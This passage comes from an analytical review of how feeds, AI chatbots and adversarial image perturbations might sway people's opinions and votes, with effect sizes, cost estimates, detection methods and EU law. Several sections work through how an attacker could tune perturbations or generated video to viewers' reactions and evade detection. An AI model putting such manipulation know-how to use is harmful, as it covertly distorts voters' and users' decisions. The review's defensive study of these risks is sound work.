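A platform can also put its own message in the feed. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million American adults saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no reminder.

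The team checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with their friends' faces than among those who saw no reminder. Without the faces, the reminder made no difference. The researchers estimated that the reminder directly added about 60,000 votes, with a margin of error from about 9,000 to 110,000.

The effect through friends was larger. For each close friend who received the reminder with faces, a user became 0.22 points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten close friends, and the team estimates that their influence added another 280,000 votes. The other 93 per cent of Facebook friendships had no detectable effect on turnout.

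*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, with about 15 million users matched to voting records. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The researchers estimate that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. This time they tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Only the banner affected turnout among users' close friends.

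Voting records are much better evidence of behaviour than survey answers. However, the reminder was in plain view, it asked for something most people already approve of, and the experiments measured whether people voted, not which candidate they chose. A platform could still tilt a close election without changing anyone's opinion by showing the reminder mainly to one party's supporters, and no user could detect this from their own screen.

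### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to test whether its Facebook and Instagram feeds affected political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first.

These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But over the three months of the study, their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

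Two related experiments on Facebook also had little effect on polarization. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Another team removed reshared posts. In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization (hostility towards the other party) was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error about the same size.

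These results rule out all but small effects of changing one person's feed for a few months. Feeds could still have influenced politics over the years without the experiment detecting it. The participants' friends kept their usual feeds, as did the journalists and politicians they heard from, and most participants had presumably used the algorithm long before the experiment began.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

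In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed a narrower part of the feed without the platform's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds before the posts appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The team classed posts with at least four of these features as hostile.

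Participants saw the normal feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) in short surveys within the feed and again on the day after the experiment.

| Change in hostile posts seen | Rating within the feed | Rating the day after | 95% confidence interval, day after |
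|---|---|---|---|
| 91% fewer | 3.2 degrees warmer | 2.1 degrees warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 warmer |
| 23% more | 2.6 degrees colder | 2.5 degrees colder | 0.2 to 4.8 colder |

The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports a shift of two points out of a hundred. The team compares this with about three years of rising hostility in the United States, which makes the shift sound larger. The effect a day later could be close to zero in either experiment, but the ratings moved in the predicted direction in both experiments and at both times.

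Most participants, 74 per cent, said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. Others guessed at changes the team had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users basically could not notice the reranking. This is unusually good evidence that a change in what people see can affect their feelings even when they overlook the change, although the posts themselves were easy to see.

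The reranking had no significant effect on time spent on X, reposts or likes. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A program tuned for engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some kept the feed they already used and others had to switch.

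Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged. Their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

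Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Among the 3,759 people who had started with the algorithmic feed, the estimated effect on the same measure of opinion was 0.02 standard deviations. This group was three times as large as the other, so the study would easily have detected a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

The researchers also found that posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22) and a smaller share from news organisations (11 per cent, compared with 27). Its share of conservative posts was two points higher, at 17 per cent, and its share of liberal posts was one point higher.

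The engagement loop could produce this result without any political aim, if activists attract more reactions than newspapers do. However, the experiment can't show what X's engineers or its owner, Elon Musk, intended. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, but they accept that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

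### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, hostility unchanged |
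| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

Longer experiments did not produce larger effects, since the shortest changed attitudes and the longest did not. Sample size doesn't explain the pattern either. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a two-degree shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which the 2020 studies were large enough to detect easily.

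Whether the algorithm is switched on or off probably matters more. On both companies' platforms, switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow. Users who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. Much of the algorithm's influence therefore remains when people switch it off after years of use.

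The results also depend on what researchers change in the feed. A chronological feed replaces nearly everything at once, and its effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, then asked about hostility. This may be why they found an effect on affective polarization in a week, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm produced none.

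X is also more political than Facebook. About half the posts in the 2023 X feeds were political, compared with about 14 per cent of what Facebook users saw in 2020. No experiment has made the same change on both platforms at the same time, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the platform.

### What lasted

Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party only until the day after the experiment. The reranking changed people's anger and sadness by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while they were browsing, but the researchers found no significant emotional effect in the final survey and think the change was short-lived.

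The accounts participants followed are the best evidence of a lasting effect. At the end of the X experiment, the researchers looked at what participants would see in a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never switched. This comparison used only the small group who had installed another browser extension. The researchers surveyed opinions at the end of the assigned period, not weeks after people had gone back to their old feed. The claim that the opinions themselves last is therefore an inference from the people who switched the algorithm off, who had originally chosen a different feed and may differ in other ways.

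If the inference is right, a feed can prolong its influence in a way that an altered picture normally can't. Someone who follows an activist after seeing a post will see that person's arguments every day, even if they forget the post itself. An altered portrait could do something similar only if it led the viewer to click, follow or subscribe.

### Feeds of generated video

A ranking program can choose only among posts that already exist. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, both offering feeds of short AI-generated videos. People can still supply the ideas in such a feed by typing descriptions. The ranking program spreads the clips that get the most reactions, and other users copy them. Ranking then shapes new videos through imitation, much as it already does when human video-makers study their viewing figures.

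Viewers' reactions could also be used to train the video generator directly. A program could make several versions of a clip, show each to a different group, keep the one that people watched longest and train the generator to make more like it. This would work even if nobody knew whether a face, a joke or a false claim had kept people watching. A company may launch an AI video feed without training its generator this way.

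Hackenburg and colleagues have built a small version of such a system for text, in which a model trained on measured changes of opinion selected a chatbot's replies. A video platform would find it easier to use viewing time, which it can measure for every clip without surveying anyone. A generator tuned for viewing time would change beliefs only where doing so held people's attention, or as a side effect of something else that did. In the 2023 experiment on X, engagement and opinions moved together. In the reranking experiment, feelings about the other party changed with no detectable change in engagement, so tuning for viewing time would probably have done little to make the feed more or less hostile.

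Such a system also wouldn't need to hide its changes in the pixels, because it could alter the story, the speaker and the words.

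## What more capable systems could change, and what would limit or expose them

Most of the perturbations tested so far came from general models of vision and were not refined using viewers' responses. An attacker with better models, millions of viewers and complete control of the picture might influence people more. Any added influence could still be lost in delivery to the viewer, and each way of gaining it leaves evidence for investigators.

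### Better models of human vision

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between networks and people that may explain why perturbations affect people so much less. Networks learn from a narrower range of images and only to classify them, while people use sight for many purposes. Most networks also lack an explicit representation of depth and separate objects, and pass information only forwards. Other teams have found that reducing each of these differences makes networks harder to fool. Since perturbations made with robust models affected people most, progress in computer vision might unintentionally give attackers better tools.

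However, robustness seems to help only up to a point. In the nine-category experiment, Gaziv and colleagues needed a budget of 9 to move a tenth of answers to a chosen category when they used a network trained at a budget of 3, and a budget of 11 when they used one trained at 10. Reznik's team later compared 17 models and found no sign that the more robust ones agreed better with people.

Fitting a model to the brain is another option. Yuan and colleagues, whose work Veerabadran and colleagues describe, trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to push pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, but the changes were easy to see. The later macaque study by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that more data would not remove every error. The fivefold loss of precision in their simulation occurred even when they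 fitted the model to more than a million pictures, about as many as ImageNet contains.

That study also found that some goals are much easier to reach than others. The model predicted shifts of roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on which combination of recording sites the program targeted, and the recordings largely confirmed the ranking of those combinations. With a better model, researchers might likewise find that small changes can easily make a face look older but hardly affect how honest it looks. They can't tell from results with cats and trucks whether this is true.

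### Learning from viewers' reactions

An attacker could also skip the theory and keep whatever works on real viewers. The difficulty is that small effects take many people to detect. When about half of people choose each option, the number needed in each of two groups is roughly

n ≈ 3.9 / δ²

where δ is the shift in the share choosing one option. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to one person who makes all the choices, half of them with altered pictures.

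| Shift | People in each group | Choices needed from one person | Time at 100 choices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 200 | 400 | 4 days |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 6 months |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 | 1.96 million | 54 years |

A large platform has enough users for any of these tests. Facebook's 2010 voting reminder reached about 60 million people, enough to run 30 separate tests of a 0.2-point shift at the same time.

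A program that searches for the best version doesn't need to prove that each one works. Suppose it makes 100 versions of a portrait whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If it shows each version to 62,500 people, or 6.25 million in total, chance will also move each result by about 0.2 points. The version with the best result will appear to have an effect of about 0.7 points on average. Half of that will be luck, but the attacker will still gain a true effect of about 0.35 points, compared with 0.5 if the program could measure the effects perfectly.

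Viewers can't replace the model that proposes the versions, though. A network's gradient shows how a small change to each of a picture's 150,528 values would affect the output, whereas each viewer provides only one choice. If a 2-point effect were spread evenly over those values, each would contribute about 0.00001 points. Even a test that randomly varied all of them at once would need around 6 trillion choices to recover half the effect. A practical system would therefore use a model of vision to generate candidates and viewers' reactions to select among them, or it would adjust only a few broad features such as lighting and expression.

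Selection of this kind should work to some extent. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some pictures influenced people in separate groups, so testing pictures on one group can identify ones that will work on others. In the British chatbot experiments, selecting replies this way produced modest gains.

The attacker also needs a reaction to measure. Clicks are easy to measure, and about 80,000 people in each group are enough to detect a rise in the click rate from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Votes are much harder to measure because elections are years apart and public records show who voted but not for whom. A campaign could survey people instead, which would be slow and expensive at this scale, or it could optimise for clicks and hope that votes follow, although the experiments on feeds showed that engagement and opinions do not always change together.

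### Tailoring to one person

The table shows why tailoring changes to one person is harder than testing them on a crowd. With 400 choices from one person, a program can detect only shifts of about 14 points or more. This fits Wei and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, where a few hundred answers were enough to model one person's perception because the digits were openly ambiguous and people's answers differed a lot. Detecting a 2-point effect would take six months of constant testing, during which the person's tastes might change.

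A company could reduce this burden by grouping similar people and pooling their reactions, as recommendation systems do, but this helps only with differences that people in the group share. Gaziv and colleagues ask, but do not answer, which of the changes they discovered would mislead everyone and which are peculiar to individuals. Either answer limits an attacker, because tailoring adds little if most changes affect everyone alike and requires data that few people generate if most are personal.

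### Repeated exposure

If each view of a candidate's altered portraits adds the same small amount a, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains at the next view, the total approaches

total effect = a / (1 − r)

How much the effect of daily views builds up depends on r, the share of the effect that remains after a day. The effect of the GPT-4o conversations in Britain had fallen to about 40 per cent of its initial size after a month. If the effect of a hidden change faded as slowly, at a steady rate, daily views would build up to about 33 times the effect of one view. If it disappeared within 15 minutes, as the last of Smarandescu and Shimp's drink experiments suggests for hidden brand names, r would be close to zero and the effect would not build up.

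The first figure is probably far too high for perturbations. People remember arguments, and the tenth view of a portrait probably adds less than the first. Repetition also gives viewers, journalists and opponents more altered files to examine.

### Generated pictures with no original

The limit on pixel changes keeps an altered picture close to the original photograph. Fully generated media has no original, so a program can freely choose the face, voice, lighting and background. Sohl-Dickstein's warning about live, personalised media in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* mainly concerned systems that generate media this way.

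The experiments on semantic edits are a better guide here than those on perturbations. A generator tuned on viewers' reactions would probably learn to produce attractive faces and pleasant rooms long before it found a hidden pattern in the pixels, because visible features have larger effects, which take fewer tests to detect. Viewers would see everything that influenced them but could not know how many alternatives the generator had rejected.

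### Undiscovered weak points in people

Some writers on AI safety expect far larger effects than any experiment has found. Wei Dai argues that human values, like trained networks, may work sensibly only on inputs similar to those already encountered. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that is "full of security holes" and has passed tests on only a narrow range of inputs. A system that searches for whatever people most want or approve of could therefore find something that exploits a flaw, such as an irresistible game or a wrong argument that almost everyone finds convincing. Dai also thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether someone has adopted the intended view, while a defender must distinguish manipulation from useful information.

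In *universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed, without measurements, how rare such inputs are. He considered only text conversations with a thoughtful person who had been warned about the danger, and counted as an attack any series of messages that made the person stop behaving cooperatively. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million a year. He suspected that some deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries would contain no attack, but not safe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰, and he was unsure where in between attacks would appear.

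A guided search can find very rare things, even though nobody could sample 10³⁰ queries. In the robust-model experiment, random noise hardly misled anyone, so misleading patterns must be rare among all patterns of the same size. The program still usually found one in at most 2,000 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on noisy or naturally varied pictures. They add that people and networks need not share the same adversarial examples.

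Critics reply that people can stop and reason, and that human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. But networks fail on pictures that barely differ from their training photographs. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but notes that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe.

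A deeper objection is that an adversarial example causes a wrong answer, so there must be a right one. Calling a bear a truck is a mistake, but it is less obvious what would make a person's own values mistaken. Dai answers that people may respond almost randomly in situations far outside their experience, and that it would be wrong to treat those responses as their real values. Christiano agrees that people behave badly on some inputs but thinks the problem and its possible solutions differ considerably from those in machine learning.

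The argument makes it likely that people have undiscovered weak points, but gives little reason to look for them in faint pixel changes. Its main examples are games, arguments and unfamiliar situations, all of which people notice. The search in the picture experiment also depended on a model that predicted people's mistakes fairly well. The nearest equivalent for beliefs and values is the model trained on British conversations, which found somewhat better arguments but no irresistible ones.

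Christiano's proposed defence would be hard to apply to pictures. He suggests splitting a question among many people or AI systems, so that each sees a piece too simple to contain an attack, but a voter looking at a candidate's picture has to see the whole face.

### The cost of computing

Gaziv and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could perturb 100 pictures in under five minutes on one A100, a graphics processor used for AI, which is less than 3 seconds per picture. At that rate, a minute of video at 30 frames a second, or 1,800 frames, would take up to 90 minutes. This assumes that each frame is 224 by 224 pixels and is computed separately with the same number of steps. A high-definition frame has about 41 times as many pixels, so if the time grows in proportion, a minute of high-definition video would take up to about 62 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the processor, the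 smaller video would cost up to $3 and the high-definition one up to about $124.

A program could save time by using each frame's perturbation as the starting point for computing the next. This might also be necessary to influence viewers, since each frame lasts only a thirtieth of a second, and perturbations computed separately could flicker visibly or blur together. The experiments on people used still pictures, so they don't show how much influence would remain in video.

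Live alteration is harder because the steps for one picture must run in order. Adding processors lets a program handle more pictures but does not remove the delay. In the macaque study, the team typically used 5,000 steps per picture and did the work overnight.

For still pictures, the computing is cheap. Training a robust model took about 8 days on four processors, which would cost roughly $1,500 at the same assumed rent. Making a separate version of one portrait for each of a million viewers would cost about $1,700. The main expense would be finding out which changes affect the judgement the attacker cares about.

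### What survives delivery

Websites usually compress photographs. JPEG, a common format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At a quality setting of 75, the standard table for brightness rounds some coarse patterns to multiples of 5 and some fine ones to multiples of 61. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 2 changes these strengths by no more than 2 on average (root mean square). Since fine patterns are weak in most photographs, rounding usually sets them to zero and removes that part of the perturbation.

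Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found in 2016 that JPEG compression often restored much of the accuracy that a network had lost to small perturbations, but was not enough against larger ones. Compression might weaken the effect on people less than the effect on networks, because JPEG mainly discards detail that people see poorly. An attacker can also account for compression when optimising the perturbation, but this would push it towards coarser patterns that viewers notice more easily.

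Veerabadran and colleagues built in their protection against rotation, shrinking and shifting in a similar way. At every step, their program applied such transformations at random and looked for changes that worked across all the resulting versions:

maximise the average of log P(y | t(x′)) over random transformations t, with no value changing by more than ε

Here x′ is the altered picture and y the intended class. The 2-point effect at the lowest pixel limit came from pictures with this protection, so it already allows for some variation in screens and viewing distance. But the experiment did not include phones, which show the picture much smaller.

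Inattention probably reduces the effect more than resizing does. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people who aren't paying attention choose at random, which pulls the average towards 50 per cent. If only a quarter of the people scrolling past a picture look at it properly, a 2-point effect shrinks to half a point. The attacker then needs about 157,000 people in each group to detect it, 16 times as many as for the 2-point effect.

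A voter will also see the candidate in pictures the attacker does not control, and an opponent can use the same technique. Each new picture needs its own perturbation, because the macaque team's model predicted no average effect from a fixed pattern. An attacker who can publish a picture can usually retouch it visibly, as Cherep's team did with hotels and houses, or write a better caption. Both are easy and need no model of human vision, so an attacker would have reason to use hidden changes only where a visible edit would cause a scandal.

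### How someone could catch it

If the original photograph is available, the simplest test is to subtract one file from the other. News agencies keep originals of the photographs they sell. Compression also leaves differences, but those from a perturbation should consistently raise a network's score for the intended quality, and should stop doing so when the investigator mirrors the differences or turns them upside down. A generated picture has no original to subtract, but two people who receive different versions of the same post can compare their files at the same size.

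Tests on a single file are less reliable. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples and showed that a suitably designed attack could defeat all of them. Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic if perturbations were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million uploaded pictures contain a perturbation, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about a million pictures, of which fewer than one in a thousand contain a perturbation.

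Investigators can detect tampering much more easily if they already suspect one source. Suppose a campaign's pictures score, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations higher than comparable pictures on some measure of tampering. That difference is too small to show in a single picture, but the average of 1,000 would be more than six standard errors above normal. An attacker who needs many pictures to make a weak influence matter also gives investigators a large sample.

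If the platform itself were responsible, the evidence would include records of its experiments, because a system that learns from viewers has to record which version each person saw and how they reacted. Auditors can ask for those records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent yearly audits and give approved researchers access to some data. An audit limited to the ranking formula could miss changes to the pictures, so auditors would also need to compare the files users uploaded with those the platform delivered.

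A randomised trial could then measure whether the changes had any effect. Piccardi's team has shown that outsiders can alter people's feeds with a browser extension, and a similar tool could replace suspect pictures with clean ones for half the participants. The trial would need 19,600 people to detect a 2-point effect on choices and almost 2 million to detect a 0.2-point effect. A platform can run a trial that large, but most universities can't. Outsiders could still test whether the pictures influence perception, since a forced-choice experiment needs only a few hundred people.

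### European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

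The ban applies even when the effect is unintended, so a company could break the law without knowing it if its video generator learned to influence viewers in hidden ways while maximising viewing time. But the ban's condition of significant harm excludes most of the effects this research makes plausible. An altered advertisement that sells a few more soft drinks is unlikely to meet that condition, while a hidden change that led people to take out ruinous loans would be a much clearer case.

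The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are not binding, but they explain how it interprets the ban. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly for people to notice and images hidden inside other images, so a perturbation that people cannot see would probably qualify. They describe the relevant harm as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A changed vote does not clearly fit any of these categories, although a regulator might well try to apply the ban to a campaign that altered an election result.

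Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The hardest part of an enforcement case would be proving that the pictures changed decisions. Comparing files can show that someone altered a picture for a purpose, but a 2-point average effect does not show which people decided differently. The law's reference to groups of people may help, because a randomised trial can show an effect on a group.

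### Developers' risk frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The companies have treated manipulation inconsistently. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

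The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, though OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a few months earlier.

These rules mainly concern models that talk with people, which is reasonable because the evidence that conversation can influence people is much stronger. They would do little to stop someone from perturbing photographs. Gaziv and colleagues used an image classifier far smaller than any advanced chatbot and published their code, so an attacker could repeat the method without needing access from an AI company.

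## Effect sizes, durations and reach compared

Few experiments on influence have recorded what people did rather than what they said they saw or thought. Bond and colleagues checked voting records, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) counted signatures on real petitions about issues such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People who talked with an AI system about the petition were over 10 percentage points more likely to sign than people who discussed a neutral topic with one.

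The table sets these results beside those for hidden changes. "Not measured" marks the gaps.

| What changed | Did people notice? | Outcome and time | Effect | Later | Possible reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, limit of 2, Veerabadran and colleagues | Probably few did | Which copy looks more like the target, while looking | 2 points (d about 0.2) | Not measured | Everyone who sees the picture |
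| Pixels, budget of 30, Gaziv and colleagues | Not measured, probably visible | Name of the animal, just after a glimpse | About 58 points | Not measured | Everyone who sees the picture |
| Pixels, any size | Not measured | Trust, belief, purchase or vote | Not measured | Not measured | Everyone who sees the picture |
| Redrawn photographs, Gebhardt and colleagues | Not measured | Pleasantness, after each picture | d = 1.51 | Not measured | Everyone who sees the picture |
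| Redrawn hotels, houses, products and people, Cherep and colleagues | Edits easy to see | Hypothetical choice, while looking | 24 points | Not measured | Every visitor to a listing |
| Hidden advertising messages, Trappey | Mostly not, but checks were weak | Choices, usually soon after | Correlation of 0.06 (d about 0.12) | Smarandescu and Shimp found nothing after 15 minutes | A broadcast's audience |
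| Visible primes, independent teams | Saw the cue, not its influence | Various behaviours, same session | d = 0.002 | Nothing to last | Everyone who sees the cue |
| AI conversation on policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Arguments in the open | Agreement from 0 to 100, at once | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | People willing to talk |
| AI conversation on candidates, Lin and colleagues | Arguments in the open | Preference, at once | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month | People willing to talk |
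| AI conversation on petitions | Arguments in the open | Real signatures | Over 10 points | A single act | People willing to talk |
| Hostile posts moved up or down, Piccardi and colleagues | 74% noticed no effect | Warmth towards the other party, next day | About 2 points in 100 | Not measured | A platform's users |
| X's algorithm switched on, Gauthier and colleagues | Posts visible, selection not | Opinions, after 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations | Opinions not measured, new accounts still followed | A platform's users |
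| Voting reminder, Bond and colleagues | Plainly visible | Turnout, from public records | 0.39 points | A single act | About 60 million in a day |

The third row matters most for the suspected threat. Apparently nobody has measured whether a perturbation changes a belief, or whether any of its influence lasts after the picture is gone. The "probably" in the first row is based on the survey of bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Its participants knew what to look for and still did poorly at a limit of 2.

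### Why the largest number does not win

Sorting the table by effect size would be a mistake, because some outcomes are easier to change than others. Someone asked to pick the more cat-like of two omelettes loses nothing by picking either. A pleasantness rating records a feeling that may be gone by the next picture, and Gebhardt's team found no significant change in mood after a whole feed of edited posts. Changing someone's vote requires overcoming party loyalty and everything else the voter knows.

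The studies also report effects in different units. Shifts on an agreement scale don't show how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among people who had opposed the position they were assigned, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. Converting results to Cohen's d doesn't put them on a common scale, because d grows when researchers average more answers from each person.

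Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that won the most signatures. Evidence that a perturbation made a face look more honest would therefore not show how many votes it changed.

### An altered portrait shown to a million voters

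Suppose a campaign perturbs its candidate's portrait at a pixel limit of 2 and shows it once to a million voters, a month before a two-candidate election. If the voters responded as laboratory participants did when choosing between two copies of an omelette image, the 2-point bias would switch 20,000 votes. This is a generous upper limit, because the participants were paying attention, compared the copies side by side, answered while looking at them and had no reason to prefer either one.

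The rest of the chain reduces it:

votes switched = 1,000,000 × 0.02 × delivery × evaluation × competing information × memory

None of the four factors has a measured value for perturbations, so the figures below are judgements.

- Delivery is the share of the effect that survives compression and inattention. If a quarter of viewers look properly and compression removes a fifth of the effect, it is 0.2.
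- Evaluation is the strength of the bias in trust compared with the bias in cat-likeness. A value of 1 means that a program can make a face look honest as easily as it can make an omelette look like a cat.
- Competing information is the share of the bias in trust that reaches the vote. The central value treats one voter in 20 as undecided enough for a face to settle the matter. The optimistic value comes from AI conversations, which moved opinions of candidates about a quarter as far as opinions of policies.
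- Memory is the share that remains after a month. The optimistic value of a third is what Lin's team found for conversations about candidates. The pessimistic value represents an influence like that of hidden brand names, which nobody could detect after 15 minutes.

| Factor | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Evaluation | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Competing information | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
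| Memory | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Votes switched per million | 0.0005 | 4 | about 1,300 |

In the central case, showing the portrait to 50 million voters would switch 200 votes. In the pessimistic case, switching one vote would take two billion viewers. In the optimistic case, 1,300 switched votes would change the margin by about 0.26 percentage points, since each one takes a vote from the opponent and adds one to the candidate. That is enough to decide an extremely close race.

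All three cases assume that the effect on votes exists. If the chance that it does is 5 per cent, the starting estimate from the priming record, the expected gain in the central case falls from 4 votes per million to 0.2.

Memory is the largest source of uncertainty, with an optimistic value over 300 times its pessimistic one. The other factors vary by 16 to 25 times. Most of memory's range lies below its central value, though. With every other factor at its central value, a bias that faded like a hidden brand name would switch 0.04 votes per million, and one that never faded would switch only 40. The campaign would need several favourable factors at once to switch a thousand votes per million.

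### Conversations and feeds

The same calculation needs fewer guesses for open persuasion, because the experiments measured opinions of real candidates among voters who already had plenty of competing information. If each point equals one vote in a hundred, the middle of the 2-to-3-point range gives a starting figure of 25,000 votes per million. The main unknown is how many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues report that participants in the British experiments of 2025 stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could stop after two, but these people had signed up for a paid study.

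For feeds, the X experiment gives a starting figure of about 50,000, because a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves roughly 5 people in 100 across the midpoint of opinion. That is close to the 5.5-point shift in opinion on the investigations into Donald Trump. The central value for delivery is a quarter, because about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed and could still be switched to the algorithm. The values for turning opinions into votes are low because party loyalty did not change. The values for memory are higher because people kept following the accounts they had found.

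| Route and case | Start | Delivery | Opinion to vote | Memory | Votes switched per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, pessimistic | 25,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Conversation, central | 25,000 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Conversation, optimistic | 25,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 800 |
| Feed, pessimistic | 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feed, central | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 125 |
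| Feed, optimistic | 50,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |

The result for conversations depends mostly on how many people have one. The figures count everyone invited, and the central case assumes that one in a hundred accepts. Among a million people who had the conversation, the central factors give about 3,300 switched votes.

Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week. A company that runs one of these chatbots doesn't have to persuade people to start talking to it. If a tenth of its users discussed the election with it, and it favoured one candidate, the central figure would rise from 33 to about 330. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could influence an election by choosing which positions their models argue for.

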